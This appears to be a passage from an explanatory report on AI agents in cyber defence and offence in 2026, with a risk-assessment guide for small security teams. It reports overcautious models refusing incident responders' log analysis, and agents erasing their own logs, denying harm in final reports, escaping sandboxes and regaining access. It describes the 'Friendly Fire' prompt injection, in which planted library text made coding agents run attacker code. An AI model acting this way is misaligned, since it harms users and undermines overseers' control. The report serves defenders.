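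Hugging Face's experience is better evidence because the attack was real. The company ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the intruders had touched. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. But Rob T. Lee, a former research chief at the security training organisation SANS Institute, writes that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real malware.

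AI helped much less with stopping the attack. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring picked up warning signs, but no responder got an urgent enough alert in time. A commentary in CyberScoop concludes that detection worked "but too late". The intruders also benefited from a credential with far too many privileges, a flaw Hugging Face could have fixed without AI. OpenAI's report treats least privilege (giving each user or program only the permissions it needs) as no less important than before.

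### What Friendly Fire tested

On 8 July, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf published an attack they call "Friendly Fire" in the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026). They wanted to know what happens when a developer asks an AI agent to check a stranger's code for security problems, a defensive use that companies often advertise.

The researchers tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products ran as installed, apart from one optional mode, which was switched on. In that mode, the agent runs commands that a classifier judges safe and pauses only on the risky ones. The researchers planted instructions in a copy of geopy, a widely used library for looking up map coordinates. When they asked for a security check, the agent ran the attacker's program on the user's machine without warning the user or asking for approval.

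The attack was written for Sonnet 4.6 but worked unchanged on the other three models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in some runs the newer models detected something wrong with the program and ran it anyway. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both answered no when asked directly whether the library held hidden instructions.

The demonstration ended once the program had run, so it doesn't show how much further an intruder could have gone. The Hacker News gives no success rate and found no reports of criminals using the method. Claude Code had also stopped a cruder attempt by another library's maintainer. Still, the same attack works on four models from two companies, which is good evidence that the weakness isn't limited to one product.

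Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about their work, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* notes that it falls outside the companies' disclosure policies. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*.

The AI Now Institute advises organisations against any use of AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It argues that models cannot reliably separate the material they read from the instructions they should follow, so no model update will solve the problem. Eljan Mahammadli of the security company Polygraf AI accepts that explanation but not the advice. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the danger comes from giving one agent untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive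 systems, with only a classifier to restrain it.

Mahammadli's narrower conclusion fits the experiment better, since Milanov and Khlaaf tested only that combination. The combination is common, though. Reading a stranger's code is normally safe because the danger starts when someone runs it. But when an agent that can run commands does the review, the review itself can let the attacker in, even if the company would have rejected the library afterwards.

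### The models that refused Hugging Face's logs

Hugging Face's responders submitted large numbers of real attack commands to commercial models to find out what the intruders had done, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. The company's first disclosure did not name the models. Its later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which, as Forlini reports, "refused a large part of that work".

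The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the attack data, including credentials, in-house. The attacking agents had no such filters because OpenAI had switched them off for its test, so the refusals slowed only the victim. Hugging Face does not say how long the delay was.

A filter that judges only the text of a request will often make this mistake. Suppose someone submits a command that copies passwords and asks what it does. An investigator needs the answer to know which passwords to replace, but an attacker could use the same answer to repair a command that isn't working. The filter can only block both or help both, and blocking does more harm to whichever of them has no other model ready. An attacker can arrange one in advance, but a victim doesn't know when the attack will come.

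Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes that defenders need open models. "You can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", he told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. His business depends on open models, but one did work in this case. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

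Dropping the filters on closed models would go too far, because it would help many attackers. With OpenAI's ordinary filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any ExploitGym exploit, and most of the attackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied were using closed models. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

However, the filters may become less useful over time. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs said that leading laboratories can filter requests, but no one can add filters to open-weight copies people have already downloaded. As open-weight models improve, filters on commercial models will stop fewer of the capable attackers, while investigators who depend on commercial models will still face the same refusals.

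### Vetted access and its critics

AI companies try to escape the dilemma by checking who the user is instead of what the request says. In April 2026 OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In May OpenAI launched a second programme, Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that Daybreak removes many of the filters that block most cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's ordinary models.

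Since August, Daybreak has had two levels. CyberScoop describes Daybreak Blue as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards, for work such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained more specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Approved security firms can build these models into the services they sell.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels. Companies and independent researchers can apply for the first, Defense Access, which covers incident response and malware analysis. The second adds authorised break-in tests, and the third covers specialised work. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by users without approval. Even approved customers may find some legitimate work blocked.

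Some complain that the filters are too broad for everyone else. When Anthropic released Fable in June, Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said it rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports similar complaints from other security professionals. These individual experiences don't show how often the filter blocks harmless work.

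The wait for approval is a more serious weakness. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within seven business days. If Hugging Face had applied under that timetable on Monday 13 July, the day the intrusion ended, it might have waited until 22 July, six days after it disclosed the attack. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after both companies knew whose agents were responsible. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack for security chiefs, says that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Brockman also tells companies to get approval and practise before they need it.

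Defenders can also lose access to AI models for reasons they can't control. In June the Trump administration imposed export controls that stopped Anthropic from distributing two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forlini reports that the administration had heard that users could get around Fable's cyber safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised a protest letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed. The restriction was temporary, but a company under attack that week could not have waited for it to end.

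Giving vetted defenders accounts with fewer safeguards also creates a risk. Attackers already steal the keys to companies' AI accounts, and keys to these accounts would be more valuable to them. A wider programme helps more defenders but also gives thieves more accounts to target. None of the known cases involves a stolen account of this kind.

### Flaws that AI found, and proofs that some are absent

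The Hugging Face attack led to some of the clearest repairs of 2026. While reviewing it, OpenAI's models found further vulnerabilities in Artifactory, the package software the agents had used to reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported them to the maker, JFrog. Willison points out that one release of Artifactory credits OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. Every company that installs the release benefits, including those that use no AI.

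Larger counts of findings are harder to interpret. ITPro reports that OpenAI says its new cyber-focused model found thousands of vulnerabilities in the core of Linux. A finding protects no one until developers confirm it and write, test and release a fix, and users install that fix. False alarms, such as those Mythos Preview raised in curl, also take up developers' time. Brockman says producing more findings that people must check is an "anti-goal". He wants agents to propose tested fixes, with a person reviewing the important ones.

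Formal verification avoids part of this work by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers, whereas testing tries only some inputs. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with verifying the core of the seL4 operating system, which took 20 person-years.

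The new proofs cover less than that comparison may suggest. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a family of processor designs, cannot crash with a memory error. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. A proof about memory errors also doesn't protect against a stolen password or a badly designed login system, such as the one that exposed OpenAI's employees.

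Still, proofs are an unusually safe way to use AI in defence. The checking program accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Even a model misled by hostile text in a library could not get an invalid proof accepted. It could prove something irrelevant, though, so a person still has to read what the proof claims.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

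As models find more flaws, companies have less time to repair them. In late June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that defenders' head start would be shrinking within months, according to Techdirt. A published fix can shorten the time further, because attackers can learn from it what to look for in systems that haven't installed it. Hacktron got into OpenAI's forum through a flaw in an image library that the library's developers had corrected a year earlier.

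But a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) nevertheless describes an indirect link to AI, because organisations were rushing to repair flaws that AI had found. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. That explanation covers only one outage, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole week's disruption to defensive AI.

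Even careful patching becomes riskier as the number of patches grows. Suppose each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage. A company that installs 20 patches a month then has about a 9.5% chance of at least one outage (1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095). With 60 patches, the chance is about 26%. If haste also doubles the risk of each patch to 1%, the chance rises to about 45%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company should first patch the flaws that attackers can reach and give the other patches normal testing.

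### When a defensive agent helps

An agent is safest when it can only read. Brockman advises companies to start by giving it read-only access to one code repository, or to alerts that staff have already resolved, and to have a person make every decision. They can then expand the agent's role in steps, up to letting it close narrowly defined false alarms by itself. In the Friendly Fire test, an agent that couldn't run commands could not have started the attacker's program.

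The agent could still have reported that a malicious library was safe, which is dangerous if the company acts on the report. Limiting an agent to the company's own records doesn't remove this problem, because security logs contain text that attackers wrote, and one of Tenet's attacks worked through such logs. Narrow permissions limit the damage a misled agent can do, but its answers still need checking.

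Isolation matters most when an agent has to run unfamiliar code. It can do this on a disposable machine that holds no credentials and has no connection to the rest of the company. Sandboxes sometimes fail. Claude Code's sandbox has had escape bugs this year, and OpenAI's agents got out of theirs through a service meant only to supply packages. Keeping credentials off the machine still gives some protection if the sandbox fails, because an intruder who escapes has fewer ways to go further.

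Asking a person to approve each command is weaker protection than it seems. Cyber Security News' *Cyber AI Agents Like Claude Code, GPT-5.5 Can Be Hijacked* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those commands may well have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands may not look closely at the next one. The AI Now Institute also warns against relying on people who are tired or short of time. It makes more sense to ask for approval rarely, and for actions that matter.

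A second model can take over some of the checking, but the evidence is mixed. Codex's auto-review mode did well on OpenAI's records of the July attack, but the Friendly Fire attack succeeded against Codex in the same mode. The results probably differed because OpenAI's agents did openly dangerous things, while Milanov and Khlaaf designed their attack to look routine.

The reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose an attack misleads the agent 10% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of bad actions. The attack gets through 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but close to 10% of the time if the same text misleads both. Ordinary software can provide a more independent check, for instance by refusing to run any program that arrived with the code under review, even if the agent judges it harmless.

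Human approval also slows defenders down, as CyberScoop's commentary warns. In July, OpenAI's agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, long enough for a person to act if an alert had arrived promptly. Later attackers may be faster. A company can allow for this by letting its agent take easily reversible steps without approval. The agent could suspend a suspicious credential at once, since a person can restore it later, but wiping a server or installing an untested patch across the company should wait for someone's approval.

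## How should a defender assess the risk?

A small security team can assess an AI agent by asking what it could do if it followed the wrong instruction, and how strong the evidence is that similar agents do so. Most of the answers are in the company's lists of accounts and permissions, so the work requires patience more than knowledge of AI. The assessment has to cover ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, because mistakes account for most of the recorded harm.

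*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined 199 reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent's actions caused harm or served an attacker. Only 72 did harm outside demonstrations and tests. Of these, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injections. In July 2025, for instance, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of the company SaaStr, reportedly because development and the live site shared a database. The researchers rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. Agents running on five current models repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard reported as the cause.

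The count probably misses many prompt injections, because a forwarded email is easier to overlook than a deleted database. Still, a team that prepares only for attackers would be unprepared for most of the known harm.

### Five questions for each agent

The team should start by listing the company's agents, including any that employees installed themselves or that came inside other products. It should then answer five questions about each agent.

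1. What untrusted material does the agent read? This means anything an outsider can write, such as email, bug reports, web pages and error logs. Another agent's summary of such material is untrusted too.
2. What can it change or reveal? The answer depends on what its permissions allow, not on what people normally ask it to do.
3. Which credentials does it hold, how long do they last, and what else do they open?
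4. Which other agents or shared services can it reach? Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a connection, even if nobody meant it as one.
5. How soon would a person notice misuse and be able to stop it?

For the last answer, the defender should count the time until a person acts. Hugging Face's security system recognised the July attack, but *Deviant Machines* (2026) confirms that it did not alert the staff on call. An agent's report of its own work is also no substitute for monitoring. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

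### Rating likelihood and impact

Each thing that could go wrong gets one score for likelihood, based on the grade of the evidence, and another for impact, based on the agent's permissions.

| Score | Likelihood: the best evidence that this happens to similar agents | Impact: the worst result that the permissions allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A demonstration or an assertion | Misleading text that a person will read |
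| 2 | An authorised test, a controlled experiment, or an incident with a probable but unproven cause | Exposure of internal material, or a change the company can undo within a day |
| 3 | A confirmed incident | A change that reaches customers, a permanent loss of data, or access to other systems |

The team multiplies the two scores to get a number from 1 to 9 and uses it to decide what to deal with first. The number only ranks the problems, so a 6 isn't twice as bad as a 3. If two problems tie, the team should start with the one that would take longer to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also advise rating an agent's actions by likelihood and impact. They add reversibility as a third factor, which is included under impact in the table.

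The evidence grade doesn't show how often something happens, so the team should raise or lower the score by one step when its own situation clearly differs from the known cases.

The choice of model can justify such a step. If attempts are independent and succeed at the rates estimated earlier from Anthropic's tests, 20 planted bug reports would have about a 5% chance of hijacking an agent at least once on Claude Opus 4.6 and an 83% chance on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

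### A firm of 50 people and its coding agent

A hypothetical firm of 50 people sells booking software to dentists. Its coding agent reads bug reports, which anyone can submit, and writes fixes directly into the main copy of the code. Customers receive that code automatically every night. The agent has a credential that never expires, and it shares a build service with the job that publishes releases. Its changes look like normal work in the logs, so a customer would probably be the first to notice a bad one, perhaps days later.

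At least three things could go wrong. A stranger could plant an instruction in a bug report, the agent could make a harmful change by mistake, or a thief could steal the agent's credential and use it directly. The first has a likelihood of 2, because Cline has confirmed a malicious release but nobody has proved that its bug-sorting agent let the attacker in. The other two have a likelihood of 3, because there are confirmed incidents of each. All three have an impact of 3, because whatever the agent or the thief writes reaches customers.

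| Set-up | Planted instruction | Agent's mistake | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| As installed | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Agent cannot write to the code | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Agent can write, but a developer approves its changes before release | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Agent cannot write and sees only public material | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

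Without write permission, the agent would post suggested fixes as comments, and a developer would apply them. This lowers the highest score from 9 to 6. The impact is still 2 because the agent can read private code and might reveal it in a public reply.

The firm could instead let the agent write to a separate copy and require a developer's approval before its changes enter the main code. The scores are the same, provided the repository itself enforces the approval, because an instruction to the agent would not stop a thief who has the credential. The firm must also keep the release credential away from automated jobs that run on unapproved changes, since hackerbot-claw looked for weaknesses in such jobs.

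Requiring approval leaves the agent more useful than removing its write permission does, but it works only if the developer reads the changes. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested approval with a simulated user who allowed only the actions the task called for. None of the five models did harm in its 27 runs. However, GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of its 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. A real developer would be less consistent than the simulated one. To keep approvals rare, the firm could have the developer review one batch of changes a day.

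The firm could lower the scores further by splitting the job between two agents. One would sort the bug reports and see nothing private, and a developer would start the other to work on the code. The developer has to read each request before passing it on. Otherwise the stranger's text can reach the second agent, which has more permissions, as it could in Google's repository.

### Protective measures and the failures behind them

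Least privilege is the best-supported defense. One stolen credential opened several of Hugging Face's clusters because it had too many privileges. At Datadog, tight permissions kept an attacker who was already running code from reaching secrets. In the rebuilt incidents, differences between incidents, mainly in environment and task, explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. Changing what an agent can reach will therefore usually reduce harm more than changing its model. Planted instructions are an exception, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in those tests and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm in 28% of runs.

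Separating systems would have limited both the Replit deletion and the July attack. When the researchers recreated the Replit case, agents wiped the live records in about half of the runs, but in none of the 15 runs where the software tests used a temporary database.

In OpenAI's case, agents in separate tests could write to the same package service. Wang, Alam and colleagues imitated this with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of the agents couldn't finish their task because a key they needed had gone to another agent. Of those 35 agents, 11 asked for their key on a shared message board when a settings file listed one, but none of the 70 posted when the same line listed a read-only service instead. When the researchers forbade messaging in another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway, though that run's instructions also mentioned scoring, which may have raised the number.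 Since the ban didn't stop the agents, a company should remove the shared space instead of telling agents not to use it.

Leaked credentials are less useful to an attacker if they expire quickly. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that people had left in a public dataset, and the Cline attacker used one that Cline had meant to delete eight days earlier. A credential that expired after an hour would probably have been useless in both cases. Expiry doesn't help if an intruder gets the key used to issue new credentials. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on another internal model found such a key among files left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. After a break-in, a company should replace the issuing keys as well.

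Fast patching closes flaws that attackers can look up. Agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through a Linux flaw that was already public. Lake's (2026) account of October's wave of AI-related incidents, *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, includes a ten-year-old flaw in PHP, a language for building websites. Patching would not have kept the agents out of the package service in early July, because they used flaws that its maker did not yet know about.

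Logs should record each action an agent takes, the account it used and the text that led to the action. The agent should not be able to alter the logs, because OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own records. Someone also needs the authority to act on what the logs show. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders understood what the agents were doing but let the test continue. New Business, a British business site, published advice that the people responsible for an agent should have both the power and an incentive to intervene.

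Companies may not need new tools to detect AI intruders. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* argues that the same signals reveal both human and AI intruders. However, Sophos sells detection tools. The AI attack it describes was also noisy, so a quieter one could be harder to catch.

No control is reliable enough to use alone, and several controls help much more if they don't fail together. OpenAI's package service was both a route to the internet and a place to leave messages, so its weaknesses undid two kinds of isolation.

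Some controls are also much easier to get around than others. In the rebuilt incidents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 7 of 144 runs when it was restricted by checks such as lists of permitted actions. It caused harm in 22 of 69 runs when the researchers changed the form of the attack to avoid the check. Software that tracked where data had come from prevented all harm by the same model in both kinds of test, although these tests had only 39 runs in total.

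### Where the official guidance differs

British and American agencies give much the same advice because they helped write the same main document, the joint guidance that CISA announced on 1 May 2026. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the dental software firm's original set-up.

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses and then expanding what agents may do. The joint guidance also describes gradual expansion, so the two differ partly in emphasis. But a firm that wants its agent to write code will find more support in the July advice.

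The joint guidance lists dozens of measures, more than a security team of one or two people can take on at once. The National Cyber Security Centre's earlier post, by David C, deals only with prompt injection and is more definite about it. It describes a rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, which gives a designer one clear test.

Some of these measures also have weak support by themselves. For example, the agencies recommend giving agents explicit "do-not-do" rules. In the rebuilt incidents that agents had repeated most often, agents still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs when an existing rule was restated. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence worked better, reducing harm to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though other models still caused harm in up to 62% of runs.

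In the joint guidance, the agencies refer readers to two general publications from NIST, the American standards institute, which did not co-write the guidance. *Zero Trust Architecture* is about checking every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network, and the *AI Risk Management Framework* covers AI of all kinds. Both predate today's agents. They can help a company set policy, but the joint guidance is more useful for deciding what a particular coding agent may do.

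The agencies' advice on human approval conflicts with a setting in common products. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide which actions need approval. In the optional mode that the Friendly Fire researchers tested in Claude Code and Codex, a classifier decides. A company that follows the guidance would write its own list of actions that always need a person's approval, such as publishing a release or deleting data.

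### Weak security or a new threat?

Security experts disagree about how much AI has changed the problem, and this affects what a company should buy. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026), a September item from the news site Semafor, mentions a research paper that attributed recent breaches to insufficient technical guardrails, not to a developing superintelligence. The item gives the paper one sentence and does not name it, so the argument needs other evidence.

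Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor, has studied break-ins by AI agents. He says the agents mostly exploit kinds of flaws that defenders have "known about for decades" (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*). Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) compares the Five Eyes' recent advice with a 1998 congressional hearing on weak computer security and finds little new in the advice except its urgency.

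Some experts also think AI companies exaggerate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that this is "not a credible warning" because Amodei does not explain how it would work. Martin's objection is a good reason not to budget for this particular disaster, but it is not evidence that agents' abilities will stop growing.

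OpenAI argues that groups of agents pose a new kind of threat. It calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and says companies should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. Arntz (2026), in *The AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face is a warning*, adds that thousands of failed attempts can hide the few that matter. OpenAI has an interest in this view because it makes the company's own failures look more excusable and because the company sells AI for defence. Arntz was writing for Malwarebytes, which also sells security products.

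OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds only limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack, though it concludes that AI makes attacks faster. But old weaknesses become more dangerous when an attacker can try more of them. Suppose a company has 40 small weaknesses, each with an independent 5% chance of letting an attacker in. A person with time to try five has about a 23% chance of getting in (1 − 0.95^5). A group of agents that tries all 40 has about an 87% chance. To reduce that to 23%, the company would have to fix 35 of the 40.

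Companies may also face intrusions by capable AI agents that nobody told to attack them. By early October, according to Sabin, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during testing. In another case, an agent looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s tested for security flaws when it couldn't get the records the normal way. It is now less safe for a company with nothing worth stealing to assume that skilled attackers will ignore it.

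If weak security is the main problem, a company should spend its money on patching, limiting access and replacing leaked credentials. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues against buying AI to fight AI. It gives PromptLock as a reason to distrust the marketing, because vendors spent weeks discussing it as the first AI-powered ransomware when it was a university research project that no criminal had used. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) quotes Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC, who similarly advises mid-sized companies to put the fundamentals first.

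If groups of agents are a new threat, those basics are still necessary, but a company also has to pay for faster defence. It needs alerts that reach someone at night, automatic suspension of suspicious credentials, and agents that keep testing its defences. AI developers may have to go further. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Cotra wants developers to make models less motivated to cheat, which a company that only uses the models cannot do.

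The dental software firm should start with approvals, expiring credentials and prompt patching. People on both sides recommend these basics, which mainly require staff time. The firm should then arrange cover for nights and weekends, since the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Continuous testing with AI agents can wait until the firm has fixed the weaknesses it already knows about, because finding more won't help a team that is behind on fixes. A larger company that runs dozens of agents with access to live systems has reason to start such testing sooner.
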